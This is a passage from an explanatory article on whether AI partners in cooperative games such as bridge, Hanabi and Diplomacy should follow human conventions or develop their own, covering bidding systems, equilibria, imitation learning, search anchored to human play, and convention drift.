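# Human conventions and machine-made conventions in cooperative games: should an AI partner follow the established bidding system or invent its own?

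## How partners pass information through bids and hints

Contract bridge and Hanabi are card games in which partners share one result but do not see the same cards. The rules forbid them to talk about what they hold. They inform each other through their moves instead, which works only if the partner knows how to interpret them. People have developed extensive conventions for this. Computer programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves also develop conventions, often quite different from the human ones. Whoever builds a program to partner a person therefore has to decide which conventions it should use.

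An agreement like this is a *convention*, a shared rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Another rule would have worked if both partners had adopted it. Bridge has the most elaborate conventions of any card game, and they developed from its auction.

### The bridge auction

In bridge, four players form two partnerships, and each player receives 13 cards that nobody else can see. After an auction, the players take turns putting down one card each. The four cards make a *trick*, and there are 13 tricks in all. The highest card in the first card's suit wins the trick, unless someone who has run out of that suit plays a *trump*, a card of the one suit that outranks the others on that deal. The auction decides the trump suit, if any, and how many tricks one side must take.

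The players speak in turn, choosing each time from at most 38 calls: pass, double, redouble and 35 bids. A bid combines a number from one to seven with one of five *denominations*, the four suits and no trump. The number counts tricks beyond the first six, so a bid of 2♥ is a commitment to win eight tricks with hearts as trumps. Under Law 18, as published by PZBS, the Polish bridge federation, each new bid must have either a greater number than the last bid or the same number in a higher denomination. The denominations, from lowest to highest, are clubs, diamonds, hearts, spades and no trump. A double raises the stakes on an opponent's bid, and a redouble raises them again. Once three players in a row pass after a bid, that bid becomes the *contract*. Under the laws as published by CBAI (2018), the Irish association, the side that made the final bid gets the contract. The member of that side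 who first named its denomination becomes *declarer* and plays both hands, with partner's cards face up on the table.

Bridge partners may not pass information through tone of voice, gestures or pauses. According to the World Bridge Federation's *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023), the law on communication is one of two that changed in January 2024, and the rules of the auction and the scoring did not change.

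The scoring gives partners a reason to use bids as messages. Suppose two partners can take ten tricks with hearts as trumps. Each trick beyond six earns 30 points, so they earn 120 whether they bid 2♥ or 4♥. In 2♥ they also get a bonus of 50, for a score of 170. A contract of 4♥ is a *game*, meaning that it is worth at least 100 trick points, so the bonus is 300 and the score is 420. The game bonus rises to 500 when the side is *vulnerable*, a status fixed in advance for each deal that raises bonuses and most penalties. Making a contract for 12 tricks adds 500 to the game bonus, and making one for all 13 adds 1,000. But partners who bid 4♥ and take only nine tricks lose 50 points, or 100 if they are vulnerable. Before they commit to a contract, they therefore want to know how many tricks their 26 cards will take together, but each partner can see only 13 of those cards.

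Partners use the low bids to exchange information about their hands. Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, a DeepMind study, point out that every bid conveys something about the bidder's cards, rules out all lower bids for everyone, and may become the contract. A player with a weak hand will sometimes jump to a high bid to deprive the opponents of the lower bids they would have used to exchange information. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, put the number of different hands a player can hold at about 635 billion, and the number of possible auctions at about 10^47. No single bid can describe a hand, but a sequence of bids can describe a good deal of it if both partners attach the same meaning to each step.

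### Natural and artificial bids

A *natural* bid means roughly what it commits the player to. A player who bids 2♦ naturally has diamonds and is willing to have them as trumps. Under the laws in CBAI, a bid is *artificial* if it conveys information other than, or beyond, a willingness to play in the denomination named, excluding information that players generally take for granted. A pass can also be artificial if, by agreement, it promises more than a certain strength.

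A partnership's *bidding system* is its set of agreements about what each call means, and a call's meaning depends heavily on where in the auction it comes. In the Georgia Tech Bridge Club's *Standard American Yellow Card*, for example, an opening bid of 1NT (one no trump) shows a hand with 15 to 17 points (four for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack) and no very short suit. The opener's partner can then bid 2♣, regardless of their clubs, to ask whether the opener has four hearts or four spades. If the opener replies 2♦, they don't have four of either, and the reply doesn't show diamonds. If the opener's partner instead bids 2♦ directly over 1NT, the bid shows hearts.

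Expert systems are much more detailed. Lockhart and colleagues mention partnerships with hundreds of pages of notes, and conventions that let one player ask whether the other holds a specific card. The opponents are entitled to know all of these agreements too. Standard American Yellow Card, or SAYC, is a much simpler system. According to eBooksBridge's *Standard Bidding with SAYC*, the American Contract Bridge League released it in March 1987, printed on yellow card, and it had nearly died out when online bridge revived it. The booklet ACBL (2006) explains that the League meant it for events in which every pair had to play the same system, so that nobody needed to ask the opponents about their bids. A shared system also suited strangers who met online and wanted to start playing at once.

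### One response, two meanings

Partners who follow different systems can misread a 2♦ response to 1NT. Under SAYC it is a *transfer*, which means the responder has at least five hearts and the opener should bid 2♥. In a natural system, a responder who bids 2♦ has diamonds and hopes to play there, while one with hearts bids 2♥ directly.

| | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
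| Opener | A K 7 3 | A 2 | A 4 3 | J 8 5 2 |
| Responder | 8 4 | Q J 10 9 7 5 | 6 2 | 9 7 4 |

Suppose the opener has 16 points and bids 1NT, and the opponents pass throughout. The responder has only three points, and the responder's hearts will be of little use unless hearts are trumps. With hearts as trumps, the pair can count eight tricks: five hearts after losing one to the king, two high spades and the ace of diamonds, so they want to play in 2♥.

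If both partners play transfers, the responder bids 2♦, the opener bids 2♥ and the responder passes. If both bid naturally, the responder bids 2♥ and the opener passes. Both auctions end in the right contract. The only difference is that the transfer makes the opener declarer, which keeps the stronger hand hidden from the opponents.

If the responder plays transfers but the opener bids naturally, the responder bids 2♦ to show hearts, and the opener takes this for a weak hand with diamonds and passes. The pair then plays in 2♦ with five trumps against the opponents' eight. The result is hardly better when the responder bids naturally and the opener plays transfers. The responder bids 2♥, and the opener reads it as a transfer to spades, as it is in SAYC, and bids 2♠. If the responder passes, the pair plays in 2♠ with six trumps. Bidding hearts again may only make matters worse, because the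 opener will then expect length in both hearts and spades.

Suppose declarer manages five tricks in diamonds and six in spades, and neither side is vulnerable. The partnership then scores as follows.

| | Opener plays transfers | Opener bids naturally |
|---|---|---|
| **Responder plays transfers** | 2♥, +110 | 2♦, −150 |
| **Responder bids naturally** | 2♠, −100 | 2♥, +110 |

In the top left cell, both partners play transfers. If only the responder switches to natural bidding, the score falls from +110 to −100; if only the opener does, it falls to −150. A lone switch from the bottom right cell lowers the score by just as much. A *policy* is the rule by which a player chooses an action in each situation. Each of these two cells is an *equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither partner can gain by changing alone. Tian and colleagues compare this to language, where a lone speaker gains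 nothing by switching from the conventional language to another, even if the listener knows the other one better.

The philosopher David Lewis based his account of convention, in *Convention* (1969), on situations like this. He defines a convention as a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation, where nearly everyone follows it and expects the others to, and each prefers to follow it if the others do. There must also be an alternative that everyone would have preferred to follow if the others had followed it, and all of this must be common knowledge among them. Driving on the left fits this definition, and so does the transfer. Lewis does not require the alternatives to be equally good. Transfers have a drawback, since a responder with six diamonds and a poor hand can no longer stop in 2♦, and one rule may well score better than the other over many deals. The transfer is still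 a convention as long as a pair would do well enough with either rule and badly if the partners followed different ones.

A responder paired with a stranger can calculate how much the lack of an agreement lowers the expected score. Let *p* be the chance that the opener plays transfers. With these hands, playing transfers earns 110*p* − 150(1 − *p*) on average, and bidding naturally earns −100*p* + 110(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* ≈ 0.55, so the responder should transfer if *p* is higher and bid naturally if it is lower. At that value, either choice averages about −6 points, whereas a pair that had agreed on either method would score 110.

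Partners who agree on a convention also need to remember its exceptions. According to the SAYC booklet, in the text on BridgeHands, the 2♦ transfer still applies if an opponent doubles 1NT, but not if an opponent makes a bid. Two players who both say they play SAYC can still reach the wrong contract because one of them forgot the exception.

### Why chess and Go are different

Some programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through *self-play*, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Those games are *zero-sum*, meaning that one player wins what the other loses. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains why this makes such programs easier to design. A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they are interchangeable, so the players can follow policies from different equilibria without either being worse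 off. A program that has found any equilibrium therefore has a guaranteed minimum result against any opponent, and it does not need to agree on anything with the other player.

The two equilibria in the bridge table are not interchangeable, because a responder following the top-left one and an opener following the bottom-right one score −150. A program that learned by self-play would settle on one of the two, depending partly on chance in its training, and would look flawless when partnered with a copy of itself.

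Learning may not lead to the better convention. Tian and colleagues describe the usual learning methods as improving one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed, and in cooperative games this often stops at an inferior equilibrium. If transfers were worth 140 points in the table instead of 110, a pair that had settled on natural bids would still never reach them by changing one partner at a time, because the pair would score lower whichever partner switched first. Bard and colleagues note an extreme case, also an equilibrium, in which nobody tries to signal and nobody pays attention to signals, so neither partner gains by starting alone.

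### Hanabi

Hanabi, the other game that researchers have used heavily, is purely cooperative and takes two to five players. Each player holds four or five cards facing outwards, so players see every hand but their own. The pack has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the group tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. On each turn a player may play a card, discard one, or give a hint by naming a colour or rank and pointing out every matching card in one other player's hand. The group starts with eight hint tokens. Each hint uses one, and a discard or a completed stack restores one. Playing a card that does not fit loses the group one of its three lives, and losing all three ends the game with a score of zero. Otherwise the group scores a point for each card in the stacks, so the top score is 25.

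Unlike a bridge bid, a Hanabi hint has *literal content*. If your partner points out cards as red, the rules alone guarantee that they are red. But Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both colour and rank for the 25 cards it needs to play. Players, including beginners in their first game, make up the shortfall by asking why a partner chose a particular hint. Suppose you hold a red 1, which is safe to play, and a yellow 1, which is not. If your partner points out your 1s, you cannot tell which is safe. If your partner points out your red card, you don't learn its rank, but you can infer that it is safe because your partner would have little reason to mention it otherwise.

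Experienced players extend the same reasoning to a move called the *finesse*. Ann gives a hint about a 2 in Carl's hand that will make him think he can play it. Bob, who plays between them, can see that the card is the red 2 and that no red 1 has been played. The only sensible explanation is that Bob holds the red 1 and Ann expects him to play it before Carl's turn. Ann therefore gets two cards played with one hint token. The move works only if Bob also knows which of his cards she means. Players usually assume it is the one he drew last, which a thoughtful stranger might guess, but it is safer to agree on this beforehand.

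### Measuring a partnership

*Cross-play* pairs separately trained agents to see whether they understand each other. It can reveal a clash of conventions that self-play scores cannot, because an agent's copy always shares its conventions. In the bridge example, a program that has learned transfers and one that has learned natural bids each score +110 with their own copies, but together they score −150 or −100, depending on who opens. Bard and colleagues similarly distinguish teams that have coordinated their play beforehand from *ad hoc* teams, whose members have had little or no chance to do so. They found that policies produced by the learning methods of the time were brittle in ad hoc teams.

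A raw score in bridge mostly reflects the luck of the deal, so matches use each deal twice. One team holds the North and South cards at the first table and the East and West cards at the second, and only the difference between the two results counts. Players convert that difference into International Match Points (IMPs), on a scale that compresses large differences. A difference of 20 to 40 points is worth 1 IMP, 220 to 260 is worth 6, and 4,000 or more is worth 24. In the example, if one team reaches 2♥ for +110 and the other team's pair, with the same cards, goes down in 2♦ for −150, the difference is 260 points, or 6 IMPs. Averaged over many deals, the differences between good systems are far smaller. Tian and colleagues report that people in computer bridge regard even 0.1 IMPs per deal as a nontrivial gain.

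Research on bidding usually leaves out the card play. After the auction, a program calculates the *double-dummy result*, the number of tricks each side would take if all four players saw every card and played perfectly, and uses it to score the contract. This is quick and isolates the bidding, but Lockhart and colleagues give two reasons why it slightly changes the game. In real bridge, a pair that describes its hands in detail helps its opponents defend, and double-dummy scoring doesn't penalize this. Real players also don't take exactly as many tricks as the double-dummy result predicts. Lockhart and colleagues cite a statistical study by a world-class player who found the two numbers close enough on average at expert level. The study addresses the difference in trick counts better than it addresses the problem of helping opponents, which matters more for bidding systems that describe hands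 in more detail.

The usual opponent in these tests is WBridge5, a program by Yves Costel that had won the World Computer Bridge Championship six times by 2018. It became the standard benchmark partly because it is free. It bids by a human system, and later programs have trained on a public collection of a million deals in which it plays SAYC against itself. Reported gains over WBridge5 therefore compare a learned bidder with a machine's version of a human system.

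Researchers have defended four policies for a program that plays with a partner. It can follow the conventions people already use, learning them from recorded games, so that a human partner has nothing new to learn. It can invent its own through self-play, on the view that people may not have found the best systems. It can avoid arbitrary signals and use only those that a new partner could work out from the rules of the game. Or it can adapt to each partner, either by watching how that partner plays or by agreeing on a convention before play begins.

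## The case for following the human system

A program that bids by a human system can partner anyone who already knows that system. In the transfer example above, the pair lost at least 210 points because one player departed from the system the other was using. A program that keeps to its partner's system avoids such losses. If the system is published, the opponents can also look up what the program's bids mean.

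Following the human system does not limit a program to human results. The system fixes what each call means, but players still have to judge which call to make. Suppose a responder has shown hearts with a transfer, the opener has bid 2♥, and the pair will take either nine or ten tricks. If the responder passes, the pair scores 140 with nine tricks and 170 with ten. If the responder bids 4♥, it scores −50 or 420. Let *q* be the chance of ten tricks. Then 4♥ is the better bid when

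420*q* − 50(1 − *q*) > 170*q* + 140(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above 0.43. A program that estimates *q* more accurately than a person will score more, and its partner has nothing new to learn.

Lockhart and colleagues built a bidder by training a neural network to copy a program that plays SAYC, using a search to find better calls, and then retraining the network on what the search found.

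### Copying a SAYC player

*Imitation learning* means training a policy to predict the actions in recorded games. The records here were the public collection of WBridge5's SAYC deals. WBridge5 also served as a *human proxy*, a program that stands in for a human partner in training or testing, and could play as many test deals as the experiment needed.

The network receives the player's own cards and every call so far, and returns a probability for each of the 38 possible calls. On deals it had not trained on, it predicted WBridge5's call correctly 93.9% of the time. But if its errors were independent, it would match WBridge5 on every call in a ten-call auction only about half the time.

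### Searching over the hidden hands

The search extends a method that Matthew Ginsberg described in 1999 for his bridge program GIB. Before a call, the program randomly deals the 39 cards it cannot see to the other three players. To check the deal against the auction, it looks up, for each call so far, how likely a player with those cards would have been to make it, and keeps the deal with that probability. If partner opened 1NT, for example, the program discards nearly every deal in which partner has only nine points.

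On each deal that survives, the program tries up to four calls, the ones its current policy rates most likely. It completes the auction after each of them by drawing calls from the policies it assumes for the four players, and it scores the final contract by the double-dummy result. One such completed auction is a *rollout*. The program then adjusts its policy:

new probability of *a* ∝ old probability of *a* × exp( *V*(*a*) / (*t*√*R*) )

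Here *a* is a call, *V*(*a*) is the total score of its rollouts, *R* is the number of rollouts, and *t* is a constant, set to 300 during training, that controls how much the policy changes. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. If *R* is 25 and one call's total is 1,500 points higher than another's, the exponents differ by 1,500 / (300 × 5) = 1, so the better call's probability increases by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the other's. If the old policy chose the better call 10% of the time and the other 90%, the new policy chooses the better call 23% of the time.

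GIB picked the call with the best result in the search, which made it vulnerable to gaps in its own rules. Ginsberg described a rule base that responds foolishly to a bid of 7♦. The search would then recommend 7♦ repeatedly, on the assumption that real opponents would make the same mistake. The gradual update makes such leaps less likely. It also keeps the agent close to human bidding, because the search never tries a call that has a probability below one in 10,000 under the old policy.

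After each round of search, Lockhart and colleagues trained the network to imitate the adjusted policy and searched again with the new network. A bid like GIB's 7♦ would turn up often in the new training data, so later rounds of search could find the right response to it. They also tried using the original imitation network for the opponents throughout. This produced agents that beat the imitation network but did not do well against WBridge5 itself, so they used the latest network for the opponents instead.

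### Which partner the search assumes

The two trained agents differ in the partner that the search assumes. The *compatible* agent's partner is always the original imitation network, while the *self-partnered* agent's partner is the latest version of its own network.

Suppose the search tries a natural 2♦ response to 1NT with a weak hand and long diamonds. A fixed partner treats 2♦ as a transfer and always bids 2♥. The rollouts go badly, so the compatible agent becomes less likely to bid 2♦ with such hands. It can still learn to bid 4♥ with some hands that have hearts, because that requires no change from its partner. If the self-partnered agent's network starts to treat 2♦ slightly differently, however, its assumed partner does too in the next round, so over many rounds the two can move to a new meaning.

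The compatible agent was retrained six times and the self-partnered agent 16 times. Both could run a larger search during play, with up to 1,000 rollouts per decision instead of 30.

Lockhart and colleagues tested each agent on 10,000 new deals, both with WBridge5 as its partner and with a copy of itself. In the first test, they had four copies of WBridge5 bid each deal, replaced one copy at a time with the agent, and added up the IMPs the agent's side gained across the four seats. In the second, two copies of the agent played a match against two copies of WBridge5.

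| IMPs per deal | As WBridge5's partner | As a team against WBridge5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Compatible agent, network only | +0.28 | +0.36 |
| Compatible agent, with search during play | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Self-partnered agent, network only | +0.11 | +0.57 |
| Self-partnered agent, with search during play | +0.12 | +0.85 |

The standard errors are between 0.04 and 0.07. The columns are different measures, so their numbers can't be compared with each other. With search during play, the compatible agent scored 0.36 IMPs higher than the self-partnered agent as WBridge5's partner, but 0.29 lower as a team. Search added 0.20 to the compatible agent's score as a partner but only 0.01 to the self-partnered agent's. Lockhart and colleagues had expected search to help most when the assumed partner resembles the real one.

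The self-partnered agent does not show what an invented system can do, because it started from the same imitation of SAYC as the compatible agent, as later bridge bidders also have. It was still a slightly better partner for WBridge5 than another WBridge5. Its creators attribute this to the strong starting policy and the gradual updates, which explore near the old system and are unlikely to reach a radically different one.

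Both agents trained against opponents modelled on WBridge5, so some of their gains could come from exploiting its mistakes. As a partial check, Lockhart and colleagues looked at the roughly 20% of deals in which one side never bids. The agents' best scores on those deals were +0.24 as a partner and +0.37 as a team, so they also improved on WBridge5 when their opponents made no bids.

### One expert and 32 deals

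The compatible agent then partnered an expert human player who had co-written the study. It used only its network, without search during play. The expert bid 32 deals eight times each, once in every seat with the agent as partner and once in every seat with WBridge5. WBridge5 also played both opponents. The partners came in random order, so the expert did not know at the start of a deal which program was the partner. The instructions were to bid SAYC as if with an unfamiliar expert, to ignore anything learned from earlier plays of the deal, and to make the same call whenever an identical situation came up again.

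The expert did 0.97 IMPs per deal better with the agent than with WBridge5, with a standard error of 0.76. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +2.5, so the agent may have been no better than WBridge5. The same network's figure with WBridge5 as its partner was 0.28. If the agent's true advantage with the expert were that size, a test with the same noise per deal would need more than 900 deals to put the result two standard errors above zero.

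The expert's comments on the hands are more informative than the score. The agent kept to SAYC throughout and differed from WBridge5 only in judgement. It competed slightly more aggressively, as modern experts do, and preferred simple, direct auctions that suffer less if partners interpret a bid slightly differently. This suggests the search improved the agent's bidding without making it hard for a person to follow. But the comments come from a single expert who helped to build the agent and had instructions to play the same system, and a casual player who half remembers SAYC would be a harder partner.

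### Self-play in Diplomacy

Both bridge agents began with human-style bidding, but researchers at Facebook AI Research, later Meta AI, trained agents for the board game Diplomacy without any human data. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one can win, by controlling a majority of the centres, but hardly anyone gets far without cooperating. All players write their orders at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, including another player's, but the support counts only if it matches that move exactly. In the *no-press* version, players may not talk, so they have to propose and accept alliances through their orders.

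In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria, which is zero-sum and needs no shared convention. Top human players could practise against the agent as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria. Its average score over 26 games was 87%, or 78% after a correction that reduces the effect of luck.

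The results were different in the seven-player game, where equally good players would each average 1/7, or about 14.3%. DORA and SearchBot, an agent that relies on networks trained on human games, each scored below that when playing alone against six copies of the other. DORA scored 11.0% and SearchBot scored 1.1%. DORA did better against six copies of DipNet, scoring 22.8%. DipNet is a weaker agent that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained on more than 150,000 human games.

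When Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time from a different random start, each version scored only 3% to 8% among six copies of the other. Neither run used human data, so the low scores cannot all be due to a mismatch with human habits. They suggest that each run settled on its own equilibrium. For example, two allies may have several equally good ways to attack a third player, and an agent that always supports an attack its ally isn't making gets nothing from the alliance.

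Another agent began self-play with networks trained on human games and kept using the original human-trained network to propose moves. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. Starting from human play had led self-play to a style that worked well with human-like agents.

### Search with a human anchor

The follow-up, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept human play in view throughout training. It extends a search method from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, which was much stronger than pure imitation and predicted human moves at least as well. The method uses an *anchor policy* τ, which is a network trained to imitate people. An agent with policy π tries to maximise

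expected score − λ × D(π ‖ τ).

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one policy is from another. It is zero when the agent plays exactly like the human model and rises as the agent chooses moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets how much this costs. The search runs for many iterations, and on each one it sets

π(*a*) ∝ exp[ (*Q*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)) / (κ + λ) ],

where *Q*(*a*) is the average score of action *a* so far and κ is a term that shrinks as the search goes on. Once κ is negligible, this becomes

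π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp( *Q*(*a*) / λ ).

Like the bridge update, this rule multiplies a prior probability by the exponential of an estimated value, and a constant determines how much evidence it takes to override the prior. Suppose people choose one move a hundred times as often as another. The agent will prefer the rare move only if its expected score is higher by more than λ × log 100, or about 4.6λ. With λ = 0.1, that is almost half the value of an outright win, and with λ = 0.0001, it is less than a thousandth.

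The two methods use different priors. In bridge, the prior is the latest policy, so each round can move the prior further from the original policy. Only the fixed partner in the search holds the compatible agent to SAYC. In Diplomacy, the prior is the same human model throughout training.

The Diplomacy agent, Diplodocus, does not itself play much like the human model. During search, it draws each player's λ from a range of 0.0001 to 0.1 to represent people who stick more or less closely to typical play. It then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, which ties it only weakly to the human model, except on the first turn. Human conventions therefore affect its play mainly through how it expects the other six players to act, much as they affect the compatible bridge agent through its assumed partner.

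Bakhtin and colleagues tested it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each. Diplodocus-High was trained with a stronger pull towards human play than Diplodocus-Low. BRBot was trained to do as well as possible against the imitation network, with no pull towards human play on its own moves.

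| Agent | Average score (± standard error) | Rank among 43 participants with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Diplodocus-High finished 14 points ahead of DORA, nearly three standard errors of the difference, which is good evidence that the human data helped. But Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. BRBot is the closest counterpart to the compatible bridge agent, so the tournament does not show whether the more elaborate model of human players improved play. The contractor who ran the tournament also mistakenly ended about the first 80 games too early.

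Three experts reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed on which version. One called Diplodocus-Low very weak and poor at cooperating. One expert complained that DORA misjudged what people were likely to do and did not allow for vindictiveness. In one game, it kept playing as if Russia would not attack.

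### Drift from a human start

An agent that starts from human data can still become less compatible with people as it trains. The 2022 study included DNVI, an agent that began with human-trained networks and then learned by self-play with no anchor. It became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. In games among a mixed population of agents, it averaged 15%, against 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. That population somewhat favoured Diplodocus, since five of its eight agents used the same kind of search, but this does not affect the finding that DNVI became worse at predicting human moves.

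The self-partnered bridge agent also trained without a fixed anchor and remained a good partner for WBridge5. But it had only 16 rounds of gradual updates, and more training might have moved its bidding further from SAYC.

Dialogue researchers call this problem *language drift*. A program learns English from people, then trains for a reward by exchanging messages with another program, and its messages gradually stop following human usage. Lockhart and colleagues describe several remedies from that field. One alternates self-play with further imitation of people. Another trains a single student on data from successive generations of teachers. A third has the speaker earn its rewards by talking to a listener that never changes, which is very close to their own use of an unchanging partner.

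Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, applied the fixed anchor to Hanabi. They first used search to model people of different skill levels, then trained an agent to play well with those models. Both stages used the same anchor, a network trained on human games, to keep the agent from drifting away from human conventions.

Agents are sometimes trained to stay close to recorded play for reasons other than being understood by a partner. *Faynt* (2026) describes an agent for the fighting game Melee that combines self-play with a penalty for departing from its supervised starting policy, though the two fighters do not need to understand each other. Bakhtin and colleagues note that earlier programs mostly used such penalties to learn faster and explore better.

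### Picking a convention from a few observations

The bridge and Diplomacy agents needed very large records because they learned from them both how to play and which conventions to use. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, separate these two tasks. Self-play can teach an agent to play competently, so the record only has to show which of the possible conventions the group follows. This should take much less data, if the group has settled on a stable convention.

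Their method adds one term to the usual goal of self-play:

expected reward + λ × (sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over the observed pairs)

Each pair consists of a situation *s* that someone in the group faced and the action *a* they took. The added term is higher when the agent's policy assigns higher probability to the observed actions.

In their first experiment, ten simulated cars moved around a grid, earning a point for each destination they reached and losing five for hitting another car. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A car trained in a left-driving group did badly in a right-driving one, and vice versa. A newcomer practising in self-play could learn which side a group drove on from 20 observations of that group, two for each car. A newcomer that only imitated the same 20 observations could not drive well.

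In the second experiment, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, so agents that trained separately did not understand each other. A new speaker could learn by imitation alone because it only had to learn which symbol went with which landmark. Imitation alone failed badly for a new listener, which also had to learn to move. When self-play was added, the listener did well after relatively few observations.

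The third was a *stag hunt*, where two agents can each collect plants worth one point or catch a stag together for five points each. A hunter who arrives alone gets nothing, so agents that learn together usually give up on the stag before either becomes good at hunting. Self-play never led to joint hunting. The researchers produced a pair of hunters by temporarily changing the rewards, then let new agents observe them. With a moderate number of observations, the new agents often learned to hunt, and they scored more than pairs trained by ordinary self-play. Here the existing convention was better than the one self-play found.

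Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove a limited result about why this works, for games in which a partner who follows a convention more closely gives you more reason to follow it too. If learning starts from a policy that already includes the observed actions, it reaches the group's convention from at least as many starting points as it would without them, and from more if the observations include the right situation. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) adds that starting from a model trained on the observations can only help. Starting this way seems to have helped a little in Diplomacy, since DNVI scored two points more than DORA, but it did not prevent drift.

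Permanently holding agents to the observed actions can create equilibria that the original game doesn't have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally everyone ends up choosing the same letter. But if one agent has to choose A, it is also an equilibrium for the other four to choose B. The added term can fade out during training to avoid this, although a constant λ worked well in the experiments.

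All the partners in these experiments were simulated agents that followed a single convention consistently. The traffic record only had to show one choice, left or right, while a bridge system involves thousands of choices. One auction in which an opener replies to 2♦ with 2♥ is good evidence that a pair plays transfers, but it doesn't show what 2♦ means after an opponent has doubled.

### How much human play is enough

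A common objection to following the human system is that few groups have a million recorded deals. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data an anchor needs in a driving simulator. They trained a network to imitate between ten minutes and 30 hours of human driving. Then they trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward for reaching the destination safely and a penalty for departing from the imitation network. Their penalty uses the same divergence as Diplodocus but in the other direction, D(τ ‖ π), so it is largest when the agent rarely does something that people often do.

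The test placed the agent among recorded human traffic. With no human data, it caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. With a 30-minute anchor, or about 200 nine-second scenes, the rate fell to 0.7%. Larger anchors made little difference. A leading imitation method caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes with the same 30 minutes of data and in 1.6% with the full 52 days. Like the result from the traffic game, this suggests that a small amount of human data can be enough if the agent learns the skill through self-play.

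The agent with the 30-minute anchor left the road more often than the agent with no human data (1.4% of the scenes with recorded traffic, compared with 0.6%). Anchored agents also took longer to finish, averaging 64 steps compared with 38, so some of the safety gain may come from driving more slowly. The recorded cars could not react to the agent, so the test measures whether it fits in with what people did on one occasion. That is easier than coordinating with a driver who is also trying to anticipate it. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far the results carry over to real roads.

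### Mixed, minority and rare conventions

The record also has to be consistent. Lockhart and colleagues state that their imitation method requires data in which everyone uses the same conventions. If half the recorded pairs in the earlier example played transfers and half bid naturally, a network that learned to reproduce the mixture would bid 2♦ with the long hearts half the time as responder, and treat 2♦ as a transfer half the time as opener. Paired with a copy of itself, it would average −7.5 points on that deal, although either convention alone would earn 110. Public records of people playing with many different partners are likely to contain such mixtures, unless someone first sorts the pairs by system.

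Sorting them by system leaves less data for each, and least for those few people play. Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not extend to the conventions of minority groups that lack both a large record and an existing program. They add that learning from demonstrations and self-play may still be more practical for such a group than programming its conventions by hand. The driving and traffic results give this some support, but nobody in these studies tried it with a little-used bidding system. Until someone does, a program that follows "the human system" will in practice follow the most widely recorded one.

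Imitation can also miss rare conventions within a popular system. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied 425 two-player Hanabi games from a website whose community teaches a published set of conventions. For each card played, they calculated how likely the play was to fail, given only the cards in view and the literal content of the hints. They compared this with how often such plays actually failed.

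In the clearest case, which resembles the finesse, a player receives a colour hint about one card and immediately plays a different card that no hint has touched. Based on the hints' literal content alone, 69.6% of the 193 such plays in the sample should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Plays that follow a hint about another card make up only about 4% of all plays, so an imitation network has few examples to learn from. The networks that Fukushima and Puphal trained on human games kept the conventions that people share with self-trained agents but lost the specifically human ones, such as this one. A program anchored to such a network could seem fluent for most of a game and then fail to respond to a finesse.

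### Keeping a poor convention

Following human conventions can also preserve one that is worse than the alternatives. The compatible bridge agent cannot discover a better meaning for a call if the improvement requires its partner to change, because the partner in its search never changes. The fixed anchor in Diplomacy has a milder effect. The agent can still choose a rare move, but only if the move's estimated value is high enough, and that estimate assumes that other players stay fairly close to existing habits.

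Defenders of the human system can reply that an agent should behave this way when its partner will not change. A better meaning for 2♦ does not help a responder whose partner does not know it. The stag hunt also shows that human conventions may be better than those a program would find alone. But this reply assumes that the partner is fixed, so it is much weaker for two copies of the same program or for a person who is willing to learn a new system. In the bridge experiment, the self-partnered agent outscored the compatible one by 0.29 IMPs per deal when each played as a team, even though it had never moved far from SAYC.

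## The case for letting the machine invent its own system

Two copies of the same program can change both sides of an agreement together, which the compatible bridge agent could not do with its fixed partner. Several research groups have therefore let programs work out their own bidding systems.

### Rules that people can remember

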